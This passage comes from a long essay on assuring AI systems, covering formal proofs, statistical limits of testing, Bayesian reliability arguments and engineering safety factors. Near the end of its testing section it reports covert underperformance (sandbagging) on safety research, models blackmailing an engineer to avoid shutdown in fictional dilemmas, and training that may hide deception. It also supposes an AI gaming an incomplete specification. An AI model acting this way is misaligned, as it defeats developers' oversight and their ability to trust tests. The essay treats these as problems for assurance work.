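A 2026 experiment repeated the exercise with an AI tester. kirancodes.me's *Who Watches the Watchers* describes testing lean-zip, a file-compression program verified in Lean, with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The experimenter first removed the theorems and documentation, in case Claude gave up on learning that the code was supposed to be free of bugs. Claude then ran 16 automated testers in parallel overnight. jmason.ie (2026) quotes the outcome: 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the application code, but revealed two bugs outside the proofs. One, which an attacker could use to disable the program, came from a missing specification. The other was a memory error in the C++ code that compiled Lean programs rely on. Lean's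 design prevents many memory errors even in programs without proofs, so the proofs only partly explain why the testers found none in the application code.

Verified components have also withstood deliberate attack. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's 2026 plan for a British research programme, cites an American military project in which components such as seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, held up under sustained attack by testers. One of the systems tested was a helicopter with people on board.

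The proof checker can also contain undetected faults, as the 2026 faults in Lean's core showed. Lean's developers now host several independently written checkers. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), disagreements between them expose bugs that no single checker would catch. Comparing checkers would still miss a fault that all of them share.

In all these cases the proved properties held, and most of the remaining defects were in places that a competent team could list and test. Far more is left unproved for the shop's model, because no proof covers its replies or what customers do with them.

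### Why certified robustness is not yet security

Cullen and colleagues argue that current certificates for neural networks may provide "more security theater than actual security". Their main point is that a certificate covers only inputs close to the one the system receives, which may not be the one it should have received. An attacker can alter a photograph until the network misclassifies it, then keep altering it until it is some way inside the wrong category. The verifier then correctly certifies that no small further change to the altered photograph would change the network's answer.

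How much this matters depends on how much the attacker can change the photograph. Suppose an altered photograph has a certified distance of 0.5. If the attacker changed it by 0.4, the original lies within the certified distance, so the network gives the original the same answer, and the attack didn't cause any error in that answer. If the attacker changed it by 0.9, the original lies outside the certified distance, and the network may well have classified it correctly. The certificate is valid in both cases, and a user who sees only the altered photograph can't tell which one applies.

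A guarantee can also hold for one way of measuring a change and fail for another. If an attacker shifts every colour value of a small photograph equally, a certificate for a Euclidean distance of 0.5 covers a shift of only about 2.3 steps. A shift of 3 steps is outside the certificate and still hard to see.

Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help attackers. An attacker who knows the certified distance can skip every input within it, because none of them will change the model's answer. They therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. They also point out that a useless classifier, one that ignores its input and always returns the same category with the same confidence, would receive a certificate for every input.

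Cullen and colleagues accept that a partial guarantee still improves security, but they expect people to over-trust anything presented as a guarantee and to neglect other defences. They argue for this prediction but give no measurements of how users of certified models behave. The prediction is a good reason to state a certificate's scope prominently, but a weaker reason to do without the certificate.

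Once the scope is stated, the shop can work out where a certificate would help. If the shop photographs returned goods with its own fixed camera, a certificate can rule out sensor noise as a cause of error, as in the factory example. If customers upload their own photographs of damaged parcels, the same certificate offers almost no protection against fraud, because customers can alter the images without limit.

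### Guaranteed Safe AI and the problem of modelling the world

Certificates of this kind concern a network's answers. In 2024, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposed certifying an AI system's effects on the world instead, using three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

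An AI might control the inlet valve of a water tank. In the world model, the level might rise by between 0 and 3 cm for each minute the valve is open, and the specification might require the level to stay below 200 cm. If the water is at 160 cm and the AI proposes opening the valve for 10 minutes, the verifier approves, because the level can reach at most 190 cm. It would reject 15 minutes, because under the model the level could reach 205 cm. It would do so even if the true rate were only 2 cm a minute and the water would have stopped at 190 cm. The AI can be a huge network that nobody understands, because the proof is about the proposed action.

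Critics doubt that anyone can build such a model for the cases that matter. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to rule out certain faults in the landing software. The guarantee did not cover a defective transistor or the success of the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

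Biology is harder still. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* aims to bound the risk from machines that synthesise DNA. Dickson replies that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one simplified cell.

Harm is difficult to define even when the facts are clear. Dickson points out that a genuine photograph shown out of context can mislead people, so a specification that forbids false images would not prevent misinformation. Hatfield-Dodds concludes that the proposal only shifts the problem from showing that an AI is safe to showing that the world model matches the world, and that developers might do better to study the likely threats directly.

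Proponents reply that a world model can be useful without being exact. The tank model only gives a limit that the water level won't exceed, but that is enough for the proof. A specification can be similarly modest. In a comment on Dickson's essay, a reader objects that the proposals never required simulating a human body, and that one suggested guarantee was a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such a machine could, for instance, reject every sequence that is not on an approved list. The proof would then be easy, but biologists would have the difficult task of deciding what belongs on the list.

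Proponents also argue that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least requires developers to state them. This is an advantage, but the stated assumptions can still be wrong, and a capable AI may make those errors more dangerous. Suppose the world model omits a second inlet to the tank. A simple controller might never use the inlet, but an AI that has learned to keep the level as high as possible may find it, and the verifier will approve a plan that uses it.

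The dispute is largely about which systems the guarantees would cover. Some proponents accept that guarantees are not achievable for open conversation and recommend them for areas with well-understood science, such as electricity grids. But much of the case for urgent guarantees concerns general systems that talk to people and may learn to manipulate them, and nobody has proposed a workable limit on what a conversation can do to a person. The proponents' best answer is that narrow guarantees can still reduce the danger from general systems, because verified infrastructure is harder for an AI, or a person using one, to attack.

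### Where the proposal stands in 2026

The largest test of these ideas is the programme that Ammann directs for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. It began in mid-2024 and runs until the end of 2027. The original plan was to demonstrate AI under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical industries and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers".

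Both parts of that plan have changed. According to *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), ARIA cancelled a competition to train specialised AI for the work because David Dalrymple, who then directed the programme and had led the 2024 proposal, expected ordinary frontier models to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this training into tools for modelling and proof. By May 2026, Ammann considered timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely, and the programme had turned to making society more resilient.

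Its first target is cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections between parts of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Software is a sensible place to start because proof has its best record there. But world models are also easiest to write for software, so a successful firewall would be only weak evidence that the approach can handle biology or human behaviour. Ammann plans to move on to physical systems, such as energy and transport, as the tools mature.

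Research on world models is at an earlier stage. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model together with a simpler symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. It cites methods for measuring the error between the two, but presents the overall approach as a vision. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, reviews 163 works and warns that accurate prediction does not by itself make a world model safe. An error in what the system observes or remembers can lead to a bad decision, and later training can make the error permanent. Training for accuracy produces predictions that are usually close, which is not enough for verification because it requires limits that always hold.

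### What cheap proofs change

Proofs have become much easier to produce since *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* appeared. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of AI agents supervised by one researcher wrote it in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). In October Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof of about 15,000 pages. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents took 24 days and found errors, mostly minor, in the published arguments.

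Nobody has to trust the agents that wrote these proofs, because a small program checks every step. The same division of labour works for software, where the main obstacle has long been the effort of proving, which Ammann notes has historically scaled poorly with the size of the system. Syme (2026), in *Lean Squad*, describes agents that studied three existing codebases, wrote specifications and proved more than 1,200 theorems with almost no human labour. They also found bugs in a drone's autopilot. In *Finding bugs that frontier models miss*, the company Category Labs reports that verifying parts of its own blockchain exposed bugs that a frontier model had missed when searching for them directly.

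Making proofs easier to produce helps less with neural networks. If a network can be fooled, no proof of its robustness exists, and even a true claim about billions of weights may have no proof of manageable length. Ammann's programme aims to avoid some of these proofs by training AI to find objects that are hard to discover but easy to check. For a controlled system, one such object is a function that assigns a number to every state. If the number is never negative and drops by at least a fixed amount at each step until the system reaches a safe state, the system must eventually reach one. Checking a single step from every state is therefore enough to prove that it will. This works only if someone can specify which states are safe.

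### Who writes the specification?

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. A reader who knows school algebra can confirm that this is the right claim. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups needs more care because it has to define 18 infinite families and 26 exceptional groups, and a mistake in any definition would change what the proof establishes. But mathematicians had agreed on those definitions long before the agents started.

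Software rarely comes with such an agreement. Suppose a program must sort payments by date, and the specification says only that the output must be in date order. A program that deletes every payment meets this specification, because an empty list is in order. The specification must also require the output to contain exactly the same payments as the input. Dalrymple suggests that feedback from a proof checker is harder for an AI to game than feedback from tests, because a proof must cover every case. This is true of the stated property, but if that property is incomplete, an AI rewarded for proofs can still earn the reward by deleting the payments.

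AI can translate ordinary language into formal specifications, but not yet reliably. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* finds that the translations usually have correct syntax but often fail to capture the intended meaning. A valid proof that a system meets a mistranslated specification gives people false assurance.

AI-written specifications have been more successful at finding bugs. In *Combining Agentic AI and Lightweight Formal Methods To Find Bugs* (2026), an agent wrote and refined specifications for pKVM, software that isolates virtual machines on Android devices. The agent found four substantial, previously unknown bugs, some of which could leak or corrupt memory. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues built an agent that infers properties a piece of code should have and tests for them. It found bugs in widely used Python packages, but the researchers had to check the results extensively by hand, because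 when code conflicts with an inferred property, either may be wrong.

An incomplete specification is less of a problem for finding bugs than for certification. A specification that exposes one serious bug has been worth writing, even if it misses ten others. But a certificate based on the same specification does not rule out the failures that the specification omits.

Quick proofs can still help people find omissions. The shop could ask an AI to search for the most expensive sequence of refunds its rules permit. If the answer were twenty refunds of £95 to the same person, the manager could add the missing cap and search again. Few organisations could do many rounds of this when each took an expert months, but at the speed of the 2026 proofs, a team could do dozens before deployment.

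This works because everyone can recognise an expensive refund, and a program can add up the money. It works less well for requirements such as "do not mislead customers", because a program can't reliably recognise violations and people may disagree about particular cases. Ammann expects that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions. The programme therefore funds research on helping people examine these, and on how the people a system affects should agree on acceptable risks. For example, a shop that tightens its rules against fraud will also refuse refunds to some honest customers. People have to decide how many such refusals are acceptable, although a prover can work out the consequences of any limit the shop proposes.

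## How far can testing vouch for a heuristic?

No certificate covers the shop model's replies, so the manager has to judge them from tests. Suppose staff pick 10,000 emails at random from real correspondence, check the model's reply to each and find no failures. A short calculation then gives an upper limit on how often the model is likely to fail in use.

### The bound from a clean test

Let p be the probability that the model fails on a randomly chosen email. If the emails are independent of one another, the chance of n replies without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. Its chance falls to 5% when e^(−pn) = 0.05, which means pn = 2.996. So after n trials without a failure,

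*p is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence.*

The 10,000 clean replies therefore allow a failure rate of up to 3 in 10,000. A shop that receives 200 emails a day could probably tolerate that rate, which means about one failure every 17 days. At the same rate, a model with 100 million uses a day would fail 30,000 times a day. The model may fail much less often, or never, but 10,000 trials can't establish that. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take 300 million clean trials. A single failure in n trials raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

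If the true failure rate were above 3/n, fewer than one in 20 tests of n trials would show no failures. A developer can easily invalidate this inference by testing many versions and keeping the best. Suppose 20 versions all fail at a rate of 3 in 10,000. The chance that at least one of them completes 10,000 trials without a failure is about 64%, and a developer who releases that version has learned almost nothing about it. Fixing the failures and rerunning the same emails causes a similar problem, so each final version needs a fresh sample.

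### One failure in a billion hours

Some systems have to be far more reliable than this. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a common requirement for critical aircraft computers, fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. By the 3/n rule, supporting the claim that a computer meets this requirement takes 3 billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 340,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take 340 years.

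NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* for a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that a system meeting this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for a first failure to 114 years.

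Butler and Finelli also considered whether developers could save time by fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over the first six stages of debugging. A straight line through the logarithms of these figures predicts that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Even that forecast is unreliable, because the line fits the data poorly. At the third stage it gives a failure probability of 1.8%, seven times the measured 0.26%, and the forecast extends the line across another eleven powers of ten.

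Testing has diminishing returns because the bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. They also give a rule for when all we know about a system is that it has run for t hours without failing. The chance that it runs another s hours without failing is t/(t + s), so after 1,000 hours without failure, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000.

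Systems that receive few inputs but run quickly on a test bench are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for their target falls to 16 days. Language models have some of this advantage, because developers can run many copies at once. A model used 100 million times a day produces as many replies in only a month as a test of three billion replies would need.

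Judging three billion replies is the harder task. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubts about the test equipment and the judging of outputs now matter more. If an automatic grader misses half of all failures at random, a clean run of n replies supports a bound of only 6/n on the failure rate. If the grader never recognises some kind of failure, a clean run puts no limit on how often that kind occurs.

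Aviation's record is the best argument against reading too much into these calculations. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that no accident to a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements. Accidents such as the Boeing 737 MAX crashes came from mistakes in the requirements themselves. Yet developers verify mainly through code reviews, automated analysis and testing, with very little formal proof. A heuristic process can therefore be more reliable than anyone could have demonstrated beforehand.

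AI developers can't assume that record applies to their systems. Aircraft engineers know in detail how their software works and have decades of experience with similar systems. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that nobody understands large learned models comparably well, so testers have to treat them as black boxes. Under those conditions, they argue, random testing and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) give very low confidence.

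### What prior evidence adds

An assessor rarely starts from complete ignorance. Design reviews, simulations and experience with similar products are prior evidence, which Bayesian statistics can combine with test results. However, assessors risk overstating this evidence. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method whose first n products have all succeeded. For someone with no other information, the chance that the next product succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%, which is far too low to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

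Conservative Bayesian inference guards against a subtler form of overstatement. The standard Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and few people can justify that much detail. In the conservative version, the assessor states only a few beliefs, and the calculation uses the least favourable probabilities consistent with them.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied this to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the 3/n rule, showing that a car is at least as safe takes 275 million miles without a death. Now suppose that, before road testing, an assessor has confidence θ that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers. In the least favourable case, the car either just meets that goal, with a death rate of ε per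 mile, or is very slightly worse than human drivers, whose rate is p. After n clean miles, the odds in favour of the car are approximately

*θ/(1 − θ) × e^(n(p − ε)).*

For 95% confidence, the odds must reach 19 to 1. If θ is 90%, they start at 9 to 1, and testing has to multiply them by only 2.1, which takes 69 million miles. If θ is 10%, they start at 1 to 9, and testing has to multiply them by 171, which takes 476 million miles. So prior evidence can cut the amount of testing to a quarter, but only if the assessor was already fairly sure. A clean run of any length cannot support a death rate lower than ε, because the assessor had no stated grounds for believing the rate was that low.

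The choice of prior matters even when the prior looks neutral. A common default treats every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. With this default, 4,602 uses without a failure support a 99% chance that the next 46 will also be free of failures. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, kept only the total probability that the default gives to each of three broad ranges and assumed the worst case within each range. The same claim then required between 39,000 and 47,000 failure-free uses, depending on the ranges. Most of the apparent reduction in testing had come from details of the default that no evidence supported.

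Prior evidence can also be wrong altogether. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, take an assessor who is 99% confident that a system's failure probability is at most one in a billion, and who thinks it is at most one in a thousand otherwise. The overall probability of failure on the next use is then at most

*0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵.*

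Almost all of this comes from the 1% doubt, so tightening the main claim to one in a trillion would change almost nothing. The same arithmetic applies to a certificate, since a 1% chance that its assumptions are false can outweigh everything the proof establishes.

Safe operation slowly reduces the doubt, which is a reason to release a system in stages. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, show how fast the stages can grow. If an assessor is 90% confident that a system has no dangerous design faults, a period of safe use supports about 94% confidence that a further period five times as long will also be safe. One safe year with a self-driving crane in a factory would support that confidence for the next five years, but if a model has 100 million uses a day, a million safe uses would support it for only the next 72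 minutes. Nobody has good grounds for the initial 90% confidence that a frontier model has no dangerous faults.

### When testing differs from use

All these calculations assume that the trials resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knows how to convert a result from one environment to another. AI developers often test with exam questions or invented conversations, but users bring problems the developers never thought of and change what they ask as they learn what the model can do.

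The trials may also be less independent than they look. If staff produce 10,000 test emails by rewording 100 originals, the model may handle every version of an original the same way. The test then provides little more evidence than 100 independent trials would, and the bound may be closer to 3 in 100 than 3 in 10,000. Salako and Muhammad note that even small departures from independence can have a large effect on conservative estimates.

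A fraudster doesn't choose emails at random. Suppose one email in ten million would make the shop's model issue an improper refund. A random test of 10,000 emails has a 99.9% chance of missing all such emails, and the resulting bound is correct for ordinary customers. But a fraudster who finds one can send it every day. Testing against a fixed list of known attacks doesn't solve this, and many defences that passed fixed tests have failed against attackers who adapted to them. Testers can adapt too, but then their attempts aren't a random sample, so the 3/n rule doesn't apply.

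Updates also weaken the evidence from testing. Zhao and colleagues consider a car whose old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to support the claim about human drivers if θ is 90%. If the assessor is certain that a new version is no worse, the old miles count in full. With 99% confidence that it is no worse, the new version needs about 19 million miles of its own without a death. With 80% confidence it needs about 170 million, more than the old version did, because the assessor's only prior evidence about the new version is an uncertain comparison with the old one. Developers of language models often change weights, instructions and connected tools, and a small change can alter behaviour in ways that are hard to predict.

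Finally, the system has to behave the same way in testing as it does in use. A language model might not, because it can respond to what the wording of a task implies. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as capabilities research. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts, so although it is evidence that framing can change performance, it isn't evidence that the model recognised it was being tested.

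### Training that improves only the test

Developers train models to behave better, often on examples that resemble the tests used to measure their behaviour. The tests can then be a poor guide to how the models behave in other situations.

Anthropic found that models from several companies sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Its follow-up study, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026), compared ways of training older Claude models not to do this. Training on good responses to dilemmas like those in the test reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also included ethical reasoning, the rate fell to 3%.

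The researchers also tried training on examples in which a user faces a dilemma and the model gives advice. These examples look much less like the test, in which the model itself faces the dilemma, but 3 million tokens of them improved the test result as much as 85 million tokens of test-like examples. Training that taught the reasons for good behaviour also carried over to very different situations, while training directly on cases like the test improved scores on that test but not on separate audits of the model's behaviour.

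A developer who had looked only at the original test could have mistaken a narrow improvement for a general one. More trials of the same kind would not have exposed the mistake, since they would only have given a more precise estimate of performance on that kind of test. Because the audits differed from the training examples, they showed that the improvement was narrow.

What a model learned earlier also affects how later training generalizes to new situations. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents discussing a specification of how the models should behave, then gave them identical alignment training. Models trained on documents about different specifications could end up with different values.

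More worryingly, training a model to pass a test may hide a failure instead of fixing it. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* borrows a distinction from industry between evident failures, which operators notice in normal work, and hidden ones, which they don't. A flat tyre on a moving car is evident, while a flat spare may stay hidden until someone needs it. Some tests of AI give a model an apparent chance to deceive its developers. If the developers then train the model to pass those tests, it may become more honest, or it may become better at deceiving them, which turns an evident failure into a hidden one. The essay doesn't estimate how often this happens, but developers can't tell the two outcomes apart from a passing score on the same tests, so they need some tests that they never use for training.

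### Estimating rare failures

Random testing wastes most tests on easy cases. Importance sampling avoids this by testing rare, difficult cases more often than they occur and then correcting for their true frequency. Suppose one email in 10,000 mixes a refund request with a legal threat, and the shop's model mishandles 2% of these. That is two failures per million emails, so a random sample of 10,000 would probably include none.

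1. Staff collect or write 10,000 emails of the difficult kind.
2. The model mishandles about 200, so staff estimate its failure rate on such emails at 2%, give or take 0.3 percentage points.
3. Multiplying by the true frequency, 1 in 10,000, gives two failures per million emails, with a sampling error of about 14%.

A random sample would need about 100 million emails for the same precision. But the 14% covers only chance variation in the sample. If the difficult emails actually make up one in 1,000, the estimate is ten times too low. If the model also fails on another kind of email nobody thought to test, the estimate leaves those failures out.

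Researchers use more elaborate versions of this method to test self-driving cars in simulation. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, note that such approaches usually need detailed records, fully specified prior probabilities or a simulator shown to be realistic. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes estimating the failure probability of a machine-learning component separately for each driving situation. If conditions change, an assessor can recombine the estimates to suit, for example, a rainier city. But dividing the data among many situations may leave very few trials for the rare ones.

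Any such estimate is hardest to check when the predicted failures are very rare, which is also when its accuracy matters most. A few thousand trials will show whether a predicted rate of one failure in a hundred is roughly right, but checking a rate of one in a billion requires the enormous test that the method was supposed to avoid. An assessor can compare a method's earlier predictions with the failures that followed, as Littlewood and Strigini recommend for ordinary software, but accurate predictions of common failures are only weak evidence that the method can predict very rare ones.

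Records of real use also have gaps. Salako and Muhammad describe a safety monitor that can make a car brake. A log might record four errors in 50,000 decisions but not whether the monitor braked needlessly or failed to brake in an emergency. The researchers show that even a seemingly cautious use of such a log can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. A safe outcome after braking doesn't prove that braking was necessary, so someone has to work out what would have happened without it. Wrong refusals at the shop are similarly hard to detect, because an honest customer whom the model refuses a refund may shop elsewhere without telling the manager.

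### Where testing is enough

Testing is enough on its own when failures are frequent enough to count, people notice them, their effects are reversible and nobody is trying to cause them. Suppose the shop also uses its model to forward emails to the right department. In a random sample of 10,000, it misdirects 200, so the error rate is 2%, give or take 0.3 points. Staff who receive the wrong email notice and pass it on. Customers gain nothing by confusing the model. If an update makes the model worse, the manager will find out within a day or so and can restore the old version. A proof would add little here, even if someone could write the specification.

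Modest reliability targets also require less testing. Zhao and colleagues consider vehicles for restricted industrial or agricultural sites, where one failure per 1,000 miles might be tolerable. By the 3/n rule, about 3,000 miles without a failure give 95% confidence that a vehicle meets that target, and an assessor with strong prior evidence may need fewer than 1,000.

Refunds meet fewer of the conditions. Fraudsters have a reason to look for weaknesses, and the shop may never recover money it has paid out. The manager can still use tests to estimate how the model treats ordinary customers, but needs some other protection against fraud, such as the daily cap on refunds.

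The number of uses matters too. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that minor risks can become intolerable when a system repeats them on a vast scale. At 100 million uses a day, an error rate of 3 in 10,000 would be a nuisance if each error sent an email to the wrong department. If each error gave someone the wrong dose of medicine, it would harm thousands of people before anyone could withdraw the model.

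## How did engineering codes decide how large a safety factor should be?

Structural engineers have a harder testing problem than most AI developers, because nearly every large building is one of a kind and nobody can load a finished one until it collapses to measure its strength. Engineers therefore rely mainly on calculation and add extra strength in case the calculation is wrong. Builders have added extra strength since antiquity, but the earliest known explicit safety factor dates from the 1860s, according to the encyclopedia article *Safety Factors*. For about a century, the committees that wrote design codes chose these factors by judgement. In 1980 Bruce Ellingwood, Theodore Galambos, James MacGregor and Allin Cornell showed how to calculate them in *Development of a Probability Based Load Criterion for American National Standard A58*, a report for the National Bureau of Standards.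 Their method still needed judgement, because it used the safety of existing designs to set the target for new ones.

### Factors set by judgement

The older method, allowable stress design, limits the stress (force per unit of area) in each part of a structure. Steel begins to deform permanently at a known yield stress. A code might require the calculated stress under the expected load to stay below 60% of the yield stress, which gives a safety factor of 1/0.6, or 5/3. Nobody knew how likely such a structure was to fail. Ellingwood's retrospective in NIST's *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design* describes the 5/3 as a value judgement by the people who wrote the standard, based on past experience.

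For timber, codes let designers use only a fifth to a quarter of the strength that small, flawless pieces showed in short tests, which implies a safety factor of 4 to 5. The factor for each material reflected engineers' sense of how variable it was.

Ellingwood thinks this approach works well when technology is stable or changes slowly, because committees have time to learn from experience. It became harder to defend as materials and building methods changed faster. In the late 1960s and the 1970s, investigations after earthquakes and hurricanes also exposed weaknesses in the codes.

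A single factor can hide large differences in safety. The National Bureau of Standards report gives the example of a structure whose weight puts one side under 400 pounds per square inch of compression, while the wind puts the same side under 500 of tension. The net tension is 100, half of the 200 that the material can bear, so the nominal safety factor is 2. But if the wind load rises by only 20%, the tension it causes rises to 600, the net tension reaches 200, and the structure fails. The report notes that engineers have attributed the failure of the Ferrybridge cooling towers in England to this effect.

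### The 1980 calibration

The four engineers wanted one set of load factors for steel, concrete, timber, masonry and aluminium. They used a procedure now called calibration, which means choosing safety factors so that designs reach a target reliability.

1. They gathered statistics on loads and strengths. The strength of a simple steel beam, for example, averaged 1.07 times the value given by the design formula. Its relative scatter, the standard deviation divided by the mean, was 0.13. The heaviest load from occupants and furniture in 50 years had a relative scatter of 0.25, compared with 0.10 for the weight of the structure itself.
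2. They calculated how reliable beams, columns and walls were if designers followed the codes then in force. They expressed the result as a reliability index, the number of standard deviations between the average margin and failure.
3. They set targets close to the indices of common designs that the profession considered satisfactory.
4. They searched for a simple set of factors that would bring new designs as close as possible to the targets.

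For a floor, the resulting rule is

*φR ≥ 1.2D + 1.6L.*

R is the strength given by the design formula, D is the effect of the structure's own weight, and L is the effect of occupants and furniture. The factor φ is below 1 and allows for uncertainty about strength. With φ = 0.85, a beam that carries 100 units of structural weight and 50 units of occupants and furniture needs a strength of 235 units, or 1.57 times the total load. With the two loads swapped, it needs 259 units, or 1.73 times the total. The rule requires more strength when the less predictable load is larger, which a single safety factor can't do.

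Engineers searched for the factors mathematically, but within limits they set. The best factor for a structure's own weight was about 1.10, but they used 1.2 because they doubted that the profession would accept the lower number. They also had to estimate how often each combination of loads occurs, without much data. The American load standard adopted the factors in 1982 and kept them essentially unchanged in its 1998 edition.

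### What the reliability index measures

A structure fails when the load Q exceeds the strength R, which is the same as saying that the logarithm of R/Q falls below zero. Galambos (1981), in *Load and Resistance Factor Design*, gives an approximate formula for the index:

*β = ln(mean strength / mean load) / √(VR² + VQ²).*

VR and VQ are the relative scatter of strength and load. The numerator is roughly the average of the logarithm, and the denominator is roughly its standard deviation. This approximation holds while VR and VQ are both below about 0.30. If the logarithm follows a bell curve, an index of 2 means a failure probability of about 2.3%, and an index of 3 means about 0.13%. Galambos's rule of thumb is that each one-unit increase in the index cuts the failure probability roughly tenfold.

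Galambos applied the formula to a floor beam resting on three supports. The 1978 steel specification let designers use either of two sets of rules. The allowable stress rules produced a beam whose mean strength was 2.6 times the mean load. With scatters of 0.13 for strength and 0.11 for load, its index was 5.6. The other rules, which accounted for how steel behaves beyond its yield stress, produced a beam about a fifth lighter, with an index of 3.5. Assuming a bell curve, the lighter beam is about 20,000 times as likely to fail. Engineers had accepted both designs without knowing this. The new factors produced the lighter beam too.

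The index also helps in choosing between a strong method and a predictable one. Suppose the mean load is 1 and its scatter is 0.20.

| | Mean strength | Scatter of strength | Index | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 2.2 | 0.10 | 3.53 | 0.0002 |
| Method B | 2.7 | 0.30 | 2.75 | 0.003 |

B is stronger on average but fails about 14 times as often. Suppose B also performs better in ordinary use, and the improvement is worth £1 per use. B's failure rate is about 0.0027 per use higher than A's, so A is the better choice if a failure costs more than about £370. In general, A is the better choice when a failure costs more than about 370 times B's advantage per use.

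An AI developer may face a similar choice between a certifiable method that performs modestly but predictably and a heuristic that performs better on average. However, a certificate doesn't measure how much performance varies, and it gives no probability of failure outside its scope.

Making B stronger is an expensive way to match A's index, since its mean strength would have to rise to about 3.57. Reducing the scatter of B's strength from 0.30 to 0.20 would raise its index from 2.75 to 3.51, which is almost as high as A's. Better knowledge alone may achieve this, because the 1980 method counts engineers' uncertainty about their own models as additional scatter. The total scatter is the square root of the sum of the squares of the two kinds. If B's strength really varies by 0.20 and uncertainty about the design formula contributes 0.22, the total is 0.30. Research that removed the uncertainty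 would therefore raise the index to 3.51 without making B any stronger.

Inspection can make an even larger difference. The National Bureau of Standards report calculates an index of 7.4 for a typical brick wall built with inspection and 4.7 for the same wall built without it. Codes at the time allowed higher stresses in inspected walls, but not high enough to offset the whole advantage.

### Why the probabilities are only notional

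The failure probabilities for A and B depend heavily on the shape of the curves. The formula above assumes that the logarithms of strength and load follow bell curves. If strength and load themselves follow bell curves instead, the index is the difference between their means divided by the standard deviation of that difference, which gives 4.04 for A and 2.04 for B. B then fails about 760 times as often as A, instead of 14 times, and A is worth choosing once the loss from a failure is only 48 times B's advantage.

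Test data rarely settle which of the two shapes is right, because they differ mainly in the extremes, where there are few observations. *Structural reliability codes for probabilistic design*, a debate paper, similarly argues that two probabilistic code formats can be about equally justifiable yet imply costs of failure that differ by several orders of magnitude.

The 1980 report therefore calls these probabilities "notional" when engineers don't know the true distributions, and recommends using them only for comparison. Both versions of the calculation rank A above B, so the ranking is reliable. But weighing A's safety against B's better performance requires the actual probabilities, which are much less certain.

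### The targets

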